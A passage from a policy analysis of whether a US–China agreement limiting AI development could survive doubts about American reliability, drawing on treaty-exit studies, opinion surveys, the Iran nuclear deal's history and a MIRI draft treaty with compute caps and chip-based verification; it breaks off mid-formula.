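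The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Schmidt illustrates it with an invented example. Before an exit, two treaty members join an average of 1.5 agreements with the departing country, and afterwards they join 0.5. Over the same period, the average for four non-members falls from 1 to 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is:

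(0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1) = −0.5

The non-members' decline is an estimate of what would have happened to members without the exit, so the exit accounts for the remaining decline of half an agreement per member. This holds only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Schmidt therefore matched each member with up to five non-members that had similar trade and treaty links with the departing country, and similar power and levels of democracy, in the four years before the exit.

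On average, members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing country over seven years than matched non-members did. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The gap was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and 9.8 per cent after four years. Non-members showed no significant change, which counts against the theory that a country has one general reputation.

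Schmidt also reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier. If changed interests were the real cause, cooperation should already have been falling by then, but Schmidt found no significant decline.

Withdrawal sometimes reduced cooperation on other subjects too. After a country left a security or economic treaty, the other members joined fewer environmental and human rights agreements with it. Exits from environmental and human rights treaties reduced security and economic cooperation less, and part of that decline may have begun before the exit.

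The effect was also larger when a major power left. In those cases, cooperation by non-members also fell slightly in the raw averages. Schmidt uses this drop only to show that non-members had room to cooperate less, but it leaves open the possibility that a country as prominent as the United States would lose some cooperation from non-members as well as members.

### How far the result applies to a deal with China

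A two-party AI limit differs from most of the treaties in the study. Schmidt left out bilateral treaties because the register rarely shows which side ended them and either side could be responsible for a later fall in cooperation. The data therefore exclude the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and they stop before the American exits from the INF Treaty, Open Skies and the Paris Agreement. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. A separate analysis by size found no significant effect for exits from treaties with fewer than 19 members.

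Schmidt thinks the theory could still apply to agreements between two countries. If the United States left a bilateral AI limit, China would bear all the harm, so the theory predicts a strong reaction. The study provides no direct evidence of such a reaction.

The number of shared treaties is also an imperfect measure of trust. A government that joins a 100-member convention that includes the United States need not rely much on American good faith. An AI limit would require China to give up something valuable and rely on the United States to comply, so the loss of trust could be much larger for such a deal than the 7.9 per cent decline suggests. The decline could also reflect diplomatic anger, which governments would set aside when they had a lot to gain.

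China never joined the two missile treaties or Open Skies, so if Schmidt is right, the American exits from them should have done little to reduce China's general willingness to make agreements with the United States. China was a party to the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal when the United States withdrew from them. But Paris is an environmental agreement, and withdrawals from that kind of agreement had a weak effect on security cooperation.

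However, officials negotiating an AI limit would probably study the American record far more closely than officials deciding whether to join a routine convention. They could learn from the missile treaties even if their own countries had never joined them.

### How allies react to American divisions

Treaty records cannot show agreements that governments never tried to negotiate because they expected the United States to change its position. Survey experiments can study such expectations by giving only some respondents information about American politics and comparing the two groups' answers.

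Myrick (2022) surveyed about 2,000 British adults in October 2018 for *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*. Some read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about policy, some read that they increasingly disliked each other, and a control group read neither. All then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

Reading about policy disagreement lowered respondents' support for future agreements with the United States by 0.18 points and their rating of it as a reliable future partner by 0.22 points. The share who rejected the idea that it would be a reliable partner rose by 7 percentage points. Reading about policy disagreement had no significant effect on whether respondents thought the United States would keep its existing commitments. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of the six answers.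 Myrick concludes that allies worry mainly about unpredictable policy, and that the damage is greater for new partnerships than for old ones.

This finding seems discouraging for an AI limit, which would be a new partnership. But all the effects were small, and the difference between old and new commitments is smaller than it sounds. Belief that the United States would come to Britain's aid fell by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant but is fairly close to the 0.18-point fall for future agreements.

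Politicians may react similarly. In *Featured Graduate Student Research*, Myrick describes a companion experiment on 150 members of the British Parliament. Prompting members to think about American polarisation led to a 10-percentage-point increase in the share who were unsure how the United States would behave abroad in ten years.

Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, tested more features of American politics. In August 2024 they surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States, Australia, Britain, India and Israel. Each respondent imagined the United States in 2028, with randomly varied details about the president, Congress and the public. The table shows how each detail changed the share of respondents who viewed that government favourably and the share who thought its promise to protect against nuclear threats was reliable.

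| Detail about the United States in 2028 | Favourable view | Nuclear promise reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarised public | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Divided government | −8.7 points | −4.0 points |
| Democratic majority in Congress | +4.1 points | No significant change |
| Democratic president | No significant change | No significant change |

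Polarisation damaged the country's image much more than belief in its nuclear promise. People can dislike a government and still expect it to keep its word, so a poll showing hostility to the United States may exaggerate the loss of trust. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,590 people in the United States and Britain in June 2025, after Trump had returned to office, and got broadly similar results.

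The finding about divided government may not apply to AI. Respondents feared that a divided government would be slow to defend an ally in a crisis. Keeping an AI limit mostly means continuing an existing policy, and divided government makes it harder to repeal the law behind that policy, though a president could still withdraw alone.

### How Chinese respondents and rival governments react

American officials often warn that partisan conflict encourages the country's rivals to act more aggressively. Myrick and Wang (2024) tested this claim and some alternatives in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*. Rivals might instead become more cautious, fearing that a divided America would look for a foreign enemy to unite against. They might become bolder only on the issues they care about most, or they might not react at all.

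In an online survey of 2,046 adults in mainland China in March 2022, half the respondents first read a text about American polarisation, adapted from the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*. It covered disputes over policy, hostility between the parties and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. When asked how assertive China should be towards the United States, the two halves gave almost the same answer on average. The text also did not systematically make respondents want a tougher line on Taiwan or the South China Sea, the issues they considered more important to China than to the United States.

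The answers about American policy are more useful for an AI limit than those about Chinese assertiveness. Compared with the other respondents, those who had read about polarisation did not expect the United States to be weaker, less active abroad or more assertive towards China. They were also just as confident in their predictions, at 75 to 80 out of 100. But the British respondents became more doubtful about the United States as a future partner.

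But the Chinese survey did not ask whether the United States would keep an agreement. Its text also concerned polarisation in general, at a time when both American parties favoured a hard line on China. Myrick and Wang note that Chinese leaders might expect larger swings if the parties came to disagree about China policy itself. A mutual AI limit could cause such a disagreement.

In the second part of the study, which concerned governments, Myrick and Wang used a database that rates news reports of dealings between countries from −10 for the most hostile to 10 for the most cooperative. They compared how eight rivals of the United States, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, treated it before and after the Capitol attack with how those rivals treated other countries. Hostility towards the United States rose slightly, but the increase was statistically significant only for periods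 of up to ten days on either side of the attack. The increase consisted mostly of critical statements. On 7 January, for instance, a Chinese spokeswoman contrasted American descriptions of the attack with those of unrest in Hong Kong.

Neither part of the study found robust evidence that polarisation emboldens rivals, but the longest period that Myrick and Wang examined ended 60 days after the attack. Such data would not reveal a government's quiet decision to avoid long-term deals with Washington. Myrick and Wang accept that polarisation can make cooperation with adversaries harder.

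Chinese respondents did react to American measures aimed at China. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which information about American trade barriers reduced support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same result. Respondents reacted this way partly because they wanted to retaliate against the United States specifically. This fits Schmidt's emphasis on direct experience and suggests that American chip controls could make an AI deal less popular in China even if nobody there paid attention to the Paris Agreement.

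### Whether a new president restores trust

In the spring of 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries, not including China or Russia. In the median country, 50 per cent called the United States an unreliable partner and 47 per cent a reliable one, according to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026). In Canada, the share who considered it reliable fell from 83 per cent in 2022, under President Biden, to 35 per cent. The share fell from 76 to 59 per cent in Japan and by more than 40 points in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, but rose from 59 to 65 per cent in Hungary.

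The survey does not show that treaty withdrawals caused these falls. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) also found widespread disapproval of Trump's tariffs and his handling of Greenland. Most interviews took place after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and opinion in some countries seems to have worsened as the war continued.

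In the three years before 2022, the United States left the INF Treaty, Open Skies and, for a few months, the Paris Agreement. Canada belonged to the last two, yet in 2022 five out of six Canadians still called the United States reliable. In France, Germany, Spain and Britain, confidence in the American president was low at the end of George W. Bush's presidency, much higher under Obama, low under Trump and fairly high again under Biden. People in these countries seem to judge the United States more by its current president than by its record, so a new president can probably improve its image quickly.

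The evidence from treaty behaviour is less hopeful. Schmidt divided the exits by whether the departing country changed its leader within about six years, after checking that exits did not make such a change more likely. Ratifications fell by about the same amount in both groups, which suggests that other governments blame the country and not only the leader who withdrew. But the comparison counts any new leader, including one who approved of the exit, so it does not isolate leaders who publicly reversed course, as Biden did when he rejoined the Paris Agreement.

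France is a partial exception. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces and told American troops to leave. Over the next few years, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France relative to other countries, but the gap had closed by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. Allies had regarded the policy as his own and expected to outlast him. Schmidt thinks the case may be unusual because few leaders dominate their country's policy so completely.

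Foreign governments could have seen Trump's first-term withdrawals in the same way. That view became harder to hold after American voters returned him to office in 2024 and he left the Paris Agreement again. Webley-Brown and Sukin's results also suggest that replacing the president would not be enough to restore trust, since a polarised public made a significant difference to their respondents and the president's party did not.

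Inkstick's *The Leftovers Part I* describes research by the political scientists Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford on what they call the turnover trap, in which foreign adversaries do not know what to expect from a new leader. A new American president who sincerely wanted to revive an AI limit would first have to convince China of that.

Withdrawal may also weaken domestic support for an agreement. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* describes experiments in the United States and Argentina in which signs that the government would leave the Paris Agreement reduced public support for it, especially among the leader's supporters. If an exit from an AI treaty had the same effect, a later president would find it harder to win the votes a new treaty would need from the other party.

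### What public opinion can show about a government's decision

Surveys are most informative about democracies, where leaders have to anticipate how voters will react. Myrick also cites research finding that much of the difference between elite and public opinion comes from demographics rather than expertise. The experiment on British members of Parliament is consistent with this, though it was small.

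Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but public opinion can still matter to them. Myrick and Wang point out that the government has relied more on nationalism for its legitimacy as economic growth has slowed, and that officials respond to the public under some conditions. They also warn against treating their survey respondents as a substitute for the leadership. People who answer online surveys in China are better educated, wealthier and more urban than the population as a whole, and the public and the elite disagree on many issues.

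Chinese officials also know far more about American politics than survey respondents do. A diplomat who has followed Washington for years would learn nothing new from a short text about polarisation, so an experiment using one could find no effect on officials even if their distrust was already deep. Officials would also weigh facts that these surveys did not cover, such as whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run and how quickly China could resume its own development.

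In the earlier model, public opinion in China affects the reward for cooperation, R, more directly than the reversal risk, q. If the public resents the United States, the deal hurts the leadership politically, which lowers R and therefore the highest q that China would tolerate. A poll could help to estimate that harm, but it cannot show what value of q the leadership has in mind. The concessions that governments make or refuse in negotiations are better evidence of that value.

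## What Iran, North Korea, Russia and China have concluded

Iran, North Korea, Russia and China have all negotiated with the United States as adversaries, and have said publicly how much they trust its promises. Much of what they say is meant to embarrass the United States, so their later behaviour is often better evidence of what they believe. Iran's experience is closest to the problem an AI limit would face, because a new American president withdrew from a deal that inspectors said Iran was keeping.

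### The Iran nuclear deal and the senators' letter

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan, 2018) points out that nobody signed the deal and that its text called the steps on each side "voluntary measures". The Obama administration treated it as a political commitment. Some scholars thought it was legally binding, and a UN Security Council resolution endorsing it may have made parts of it binding. But if the administration was right, a later president could leave without breaking any law.

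The administration chose this form because it could not win a Senate vote. Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that the deal was not a treaty "because you can't pass a treaty anymore". Groves (2015) condemned this remark as mere expedience in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate*. Kerry was right that the deal lacked the votes. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in favour, but in September 2015, 58 senators, including every Republican, voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal. The other 42 were able to block the resolution because ending debate takes 60 votes.

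In March 2015, during the nuclear talks, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 fellow Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a deal might not last. They said they were writing because the Iranians might not fully understand the American constitutional system (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*). Obama would leave office in January 2017, they wrote, while most of the senators would stay much longer, "perhaps decades", and the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen" (Spokane Public Radio, *47 GOP Senators Tell Iran They May Not Honor A Nuclear Deal*, 2015).

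The Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders* reports that Obama accused the senators of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that a change of administration would not free the United States from its international obligations. His reply depended on the agreement being binding, but the Obama administration did not think it was.

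Opposition at home can help a negotiator, who can tell the other side that Congress will reject a weak deal. Myrick (2026) argues in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* that extreme polarisation removed this advantage. The White House had expected some moderate Republican senators to support an agreement with Iran, but with a presidential primary approaching, the party had more to gain by attacking it. Iran could not have won those senators over with a few more concessions.

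At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2015, Representative Lois Frankel asked whether a future president could refuse to abide by the deal. "Absolutely," Kerry replied, but he predicted that no president would choose to if it was working. He was relying on the deal's benefits to keep future presidents in it, and his prediction failed in less than three years.

The deal's design also made it easy for the United States to leave. Iran had to take physical steps, such as removing two-thirds of its centrifuges and filling the core of a reactor with concrete. Most of the American concessions were temporary. Obama revoked executive orders that a successor could reissue, and suspended sanctions laws with waivers lasting between 120 days and a year. A president could bring those sanctions back by not renewing a waiver. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told the House that Congress would probably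 not have to repeal the sanctions for eight years or more.

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. Trump objected to the terms, because some limits would expire and none covered Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran therefore could not have prevented the exit by complying, just as Russia could not have prevented the US exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

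### Guarantees that no president could give

When President Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would never reimpose the sanctions. The administration answered that it could not guarantee what another president might do, according to The Iran Primer, a reference website. American officials said that a legal guarantee would require a treaty backed by two-thirds of the Senate, the Arms Control Association reported. Even a treaty would not have been a firm guarantee, since presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate.

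Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, then suggested a weaker assurance. He said Iranians could not accept a head of state's word as a guarantee, and proposed that Western parliaments or their speakers, including the US Congress, make a political statement committing themselves to the deal, according to Ahram Online. The statement would have had no legal force, but it would have shown Iran whether the opposition would defend the deal. An American official quoted by Sawt Beirut said there was "no such thing as a guarantee".

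By March 2022 the negotiators had a text that settled almost every substantive issue. The International Crisis Group attributed the ensuing stalemate partly to Iran's demand for protection against another American exit. The other obstacle was an IAEA investigation into Iran's past activities at undeclared sites. That August a European official claimed to have "quite substantial guarantees", but The Times of Israel's *Top EU official notes progress in renewed Iran talks* (2022) reported that several Republican presidential hopefuls had already pledged to leave the deal again. The talks failed that autumn.

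After Trump returned to office, attacks on Iran twice interrupted its negotiations with the United States. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before a planned round of talks, and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 27 February 2026 Oman's foreign minister said new talks had produced a very important breakthrough, according to TRT World's *US faces test over balancing Iran diplomacy and Israel policy*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

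On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. Each country promised not to start another war against the other, and the United States promised to end all its sanctions on Iran. They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final nuclear deal (Davenport, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). According to an Iranian news agency, a draft said the Security Council would approve the final deal (cited in Sputnik, *US-Iran Deal to be Finalized by UNSC*, 2026). But an American official said either side could walk away until they had a binding agreement (Dawn, *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes*, 2026).

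The ceasefire lasted two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, and on 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire "over" (Lawfare, 2026). The 60 days ended in August without a deal. By then both countries had violated the ceasefire, according to *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (Davenport, 2026).

In early November, with American strikes continuing, a senior Iranian official said the two sides were still far apart (Hafezi, 2026, *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*). On 20 November Foreign Minister Abbas Araqchi said Iran wanted guarantees that Washington was serious before going further. Trump said Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept (Reuters, 2026, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*).

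Iran's leaders have continued to negotiate despite this, but they now ask for more in advance. In 2015 they accepted an unsigned political commitment. By 2021 they wanted a guarantee that a future president would not withdraw, and by late 2026 they also wanted proof that the current president was sincere.

### North Korea and the example of Libya

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and other facilities that could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and steps towards normal relations. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress less than three weeks later. Fuel deliveries often ran late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

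But North Korea was also seeking a second way to make a bomb. In October 2002 American officials accused it of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, which it denied. The United States stopped the fuel shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and the plutonium freeze ended after eight years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

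Each side has used this history against the other. At the House hearing on the Iran deal, Representative Scott Perry read out President Clinton's 1994 assurance that inspectors would make sure North Korea kept its commitments. North Korean officials describe the same history as one of American delay and hostility.

North Korea has cited Libya as a warning against disarming. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 the United States and its allies bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. Days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had talked Libya into disarming and then attacked it. The ministry raised Libya again in 2018, when John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed it as a model for North Korean disarmament.

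The United States had not promised Gaddafi protection from an uprising. But a government that gives up its deterrent has less power afterward to make others keep their promises to it. This worry applies less to China, which would still have nuclear weapons under an AI limit.

### What Russian officials say

Russian officials have called the United States *nedogovorosposobny*, roughly "incapable of keeping an agreement", since at least 2016, when a ceasefire in Syria collapsed.

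Russia and China's best evidence against trusting American promises is the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They can also reasonably point to the Libyan war. Both abstained in March 2011 when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and both later complained that NATO had used the resolution to overthrow a government.

A third complaint, that the West broke a promise not to expand NATO, is much weaker. During talks about German reunification in February 1990, Secretary of State James Baker told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" eastward. But the treaty that settled Germany's status contains no such promise and restricts only foreign troops and nuclear weapons in the former East Germany. The episode shows how little a government can rely on an oral assurance. The complaint became propaganda when President Putin used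 it to help justify invading Ukraine, whose borders Russia had promised in writing in 1994 to respect.

Putin also disputes that American elections matter much. In a 2017 interview with the French newspaper *Le Figaro*, he said he had dealt with three American presidents and that policy stayed the same because men in dark suits told each new one how things were done. If he meant it, he expects a permanent bureaucracy to obstruct deals with Russia whoever wins, and a law that made withdrawal harder would not reassure him about that. But he has not treated American promises as worthless, since he extended New START with Biden within two weeks of Biden taking office.

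### What China says about American promises

Chinese commentators often call American withdrawals *tuiqun*, the term for leaving a group chat. Chinese officials have a stock phrase accusing the United States of using international rules when they suit it and discarding them when they do not. In 2022 the foreign ministry published a long criticism of American policy that listed exits from the INF Treaty, Open Skies, the Iran deal and other agreements.

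Some of this criticism is self-interested. China said it deeply regretted the end of the INF Treaty in 2019, but that treaty had barred the United States from having a class of missiles that China was free to build. China has a stronger complaint about the Iran deal, because it was a party to the deal and Chinese companies lost business when American sanctions returned.

China's longest-running complaint is about a promise the United States made directly to it. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the Reagan administration said its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. Officials told Congress that the communiqué was a statement of policy, not a binding agreement. Reagan also wrote in a private memorandum that any reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. In September 1992 President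 George H. W. Bush, who was running for re-election, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

China regards that sale and many later ones as violations. American officials reply that China's military build-up has removed the condition on which the reductions depended. The two governments never agreed in the text whether the reductions were conditional. An AI limit could fail for the same reason if American officials privately assumed that it depended on Chinese conduct elsewhere, such as towards Taiwan.

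More recent disputes have involved changes of policy within one presidency. In September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had announced a series of new restrictions within 20 days of the talks. China then tightened its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. At the end of October the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

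None of these complaints is mainly about elections. The official phrase about rules implies that any American government will leave a deal once it stops being useful. Many Chinese analysts also think that both American parties want to hold China back, which would make it matter less who wins an election. Myrick gives some support to this view, since she lists technological competitiveness and defence investment among the subjects on which Congress remains fairly united.

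If Chinese leaders share this view, a Senate vote would reassure them less than evidence that a limit served lasting American interests. They may still worry privately about American elections. Their public statements are a poor guide to what they believe, because it suits Beijing to describe the United States as selfish whoever governs it.

Chinese officials have said little in public about whether an American limit on AI would survive a change of president, and have complained much more about chip controls. After the first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, China reported that it had stated its firm position on American restrictions against its AI industry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were harming joint efforts to manage AI's risks. Yuyuan Tantian came closer to addressing reliability when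 it objected to an incident channel that was merely verbal.

### Why Beijing keeps proposing cooperation

China has nevertheless repeatedly proposed cooperation on AI. In October 2023 President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that called for AI to remain under human control and opposed barriers to other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

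The simplest explanation is that these proposals require little of China. None would cap the size of Chinese training runs or let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. A government can propose a dialogue with a partner it distrusts because it loses almost nothing if the partner walks out.

China also gains diplomatically. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The United States has since rejected global AI rules, which has made it easier for China to present itself as the responsible power. A diplomatic motive would explain why so many of China's proposals are about development and access, which appeal to poorer countries, and so few are about limits.

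Fear of the technology is probably a real motive too. In September 2024 a Chinese standards body published an AI safety framework that included the risk of humans losing control of advanced systems. It wrote the framework mainly for Chinese developers and regulators, which makes the document better evidence of concern than a speech to foreign diplomats. American analysts have also treated the danger as shared by both countries. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September meeting. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), analysts warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

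China has asked for fewer restrictions on chips, which would let Chinese companies move faster, rather than for a mutual cap on AI. If its main aim were to slow the leader down, as some Americans suspect, it would presumably be asking for a cap. A cap would help whichever country was behind if it stopped the leader first and left the follower time to catch up.

China has made most of its proposals so far because they require little of it and bring diplomatic advantage, though concern about losing control of AI may explain some of the rest. A Chinese offer to accept inspections would be much stronger evidence that China wanted a limit, because it would require far more of China and be hard to take back.

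### American doubts about China and Russia

American officials also accuse China of breaking promises. In 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it was building artificial islands. China later put missiles there, which it described as defensive. In the same week as Xi's statement, he and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. American officials saw a decline in such hacking at first but said in 2018 that China was breaking the agreement. In a January 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy far more American goods and services over two years. It bought less than 60 per cent of the promised total, though the pandemic disrupted trade.

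China has also suspended talks to punish the United States over other disputes. It cut off military and climate talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China might also close an AI incident channel during a crisis over Taiwan, when both countries would need it most.

American officials worry most about what China hides. In 2021 civilian researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China's deserts. Building them broke no treaty, but China had not announced them. A hidden data centre would be harder to recognise from space because it can look like an ordinary warehouse.

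Moscow set the worst precedent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin. Russia's later violation of the INF Treaty gave American officials another reason to doubt any promise they could not check.

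### Elections compared with secrecy

China mainly risks an open American exit, while the United States mainly risks hidden Chinese cheating. Hidden cheating does more damage each time it happens, because the victim goes on keeping the limit. The earlier model can be used from the American side, with q as the chance per term that China starts to cheat and f as the fraction of a term before the United States finds out. With T = 5 and S = −5, the United States keeps the deal if:

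q ≤ 1.2 / (3.2 + 4.8f)

If inspectors take a full term to detect the cheating, the highest tolerable risk is 15 per cent. If they detect it within six months, f is one-eighth and the limit rises to about 32 per cent. If they detect it immediately, the limit is 37.5 per cent, the same as for an open exit.

Secrecy is therefore the worse problem at first, but inspections can reduce it. Inspections cannot help China predict who will win the next American election, but American politics gives plenty of warning of a reversal. Trump campaigned against the Iran deal for more than two years before he left it. Congress, courts and journalists would also make a large secret American programme difficult, though not impossible, to hide for long.

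China could also suddenly reverse its policy, and its political secrecy makes that risk harder to judge. Xi is 73 and has no publicly designated successor. American presidential elections follow a fixed schedule, but American negotiators do not know when China will next change its leader, or whether the next leader will want to keep an AI limit.

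## Agreement designs that depend less on trust

China might accept an AI limit without trusting the next American president if breaking it would be slow, be easy to notice and bring little benefit. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the most detailed designs for such a limit, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its 15 draft articles are meant to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people at every mental task until it can be done safely, which could take decades. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

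### How the MIRI draft would work

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none. Companies could keep running models they trained before the agreement, but could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, which is 100 times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

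The draft would enforce the caps by controlling chips. Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster too small for monitoring could break the ban only very slowly.

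An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body under the Council would run the monitoring. Its director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could also amend the agreement itself. This would avoid the kind of delay that sank the 1997 changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, though American senators might object to losing their vote on amendments.

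A serious weakness of the consensus rule is that either country could veto inspections of suspected secret sites on its own territory, because these inspections need the Council's approval. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, though no member has done so, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. An American president hostile to the agreement could also use the veto to block inspections and stricter thresholds without withdrawing.

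The draft treats countries outside the agreement harshly because they could catch up with its members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China made a deal, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. MIRI also suggests offering access to members' computing clusters to countries that join, and banning imports of AI services from countries that do not. As a last resort, the draft authorises sabotage or military strikes against any project to build superintelligence, wherever it is.

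### What inspectors could check

Verification addresses the danger that one side will cheat while the other keeps the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, monitoring known facilities and finding hidden ones.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms supply the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

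In a known facility, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared computations to check the results. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the power cut off.

Hidden facilities are the hardest part of verification. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its small building. In one test, software that searches satellite images found all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

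These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could hide 100,000 H100s under the sea only in demanding conditions, and that hiding them in a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

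A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break the ban quickly. At the speed assumed for the 16-chip cluster, it would pass 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours and 10²⁶ in about four months. Inspectors would have little chance of catching a run just above the cap while it was under way, so they would have to find the site beforehand. Builders, technicians or suppliers might report it, so the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

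Research into better algorithms is even harder to check. Scher cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them.

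Scher lists 28 possible ways to check or discourage forbidden research, including interviews, resident auditors and software that reviews a company's code. These methods are plausible while only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the field. They will work less well as AI systems take over the research, because a developer can copy and hide an AI system far more easily than a team of scientists. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people closely.

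### How much warning a deal needs

In the earlier model, China or the United States could accept a higher risk of cheating if inspectors detected it sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much monitoring a pause needs and how that changes over time.

Suppose that one side cheats. If the other side finds out in time, it resumes development and the cheater gets only P, the payoff from a renewed race. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Let w be the number of months the victim has to respond, and m the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would produce. The chance that the cheater escapes discovery is e^(−mw), so keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if:

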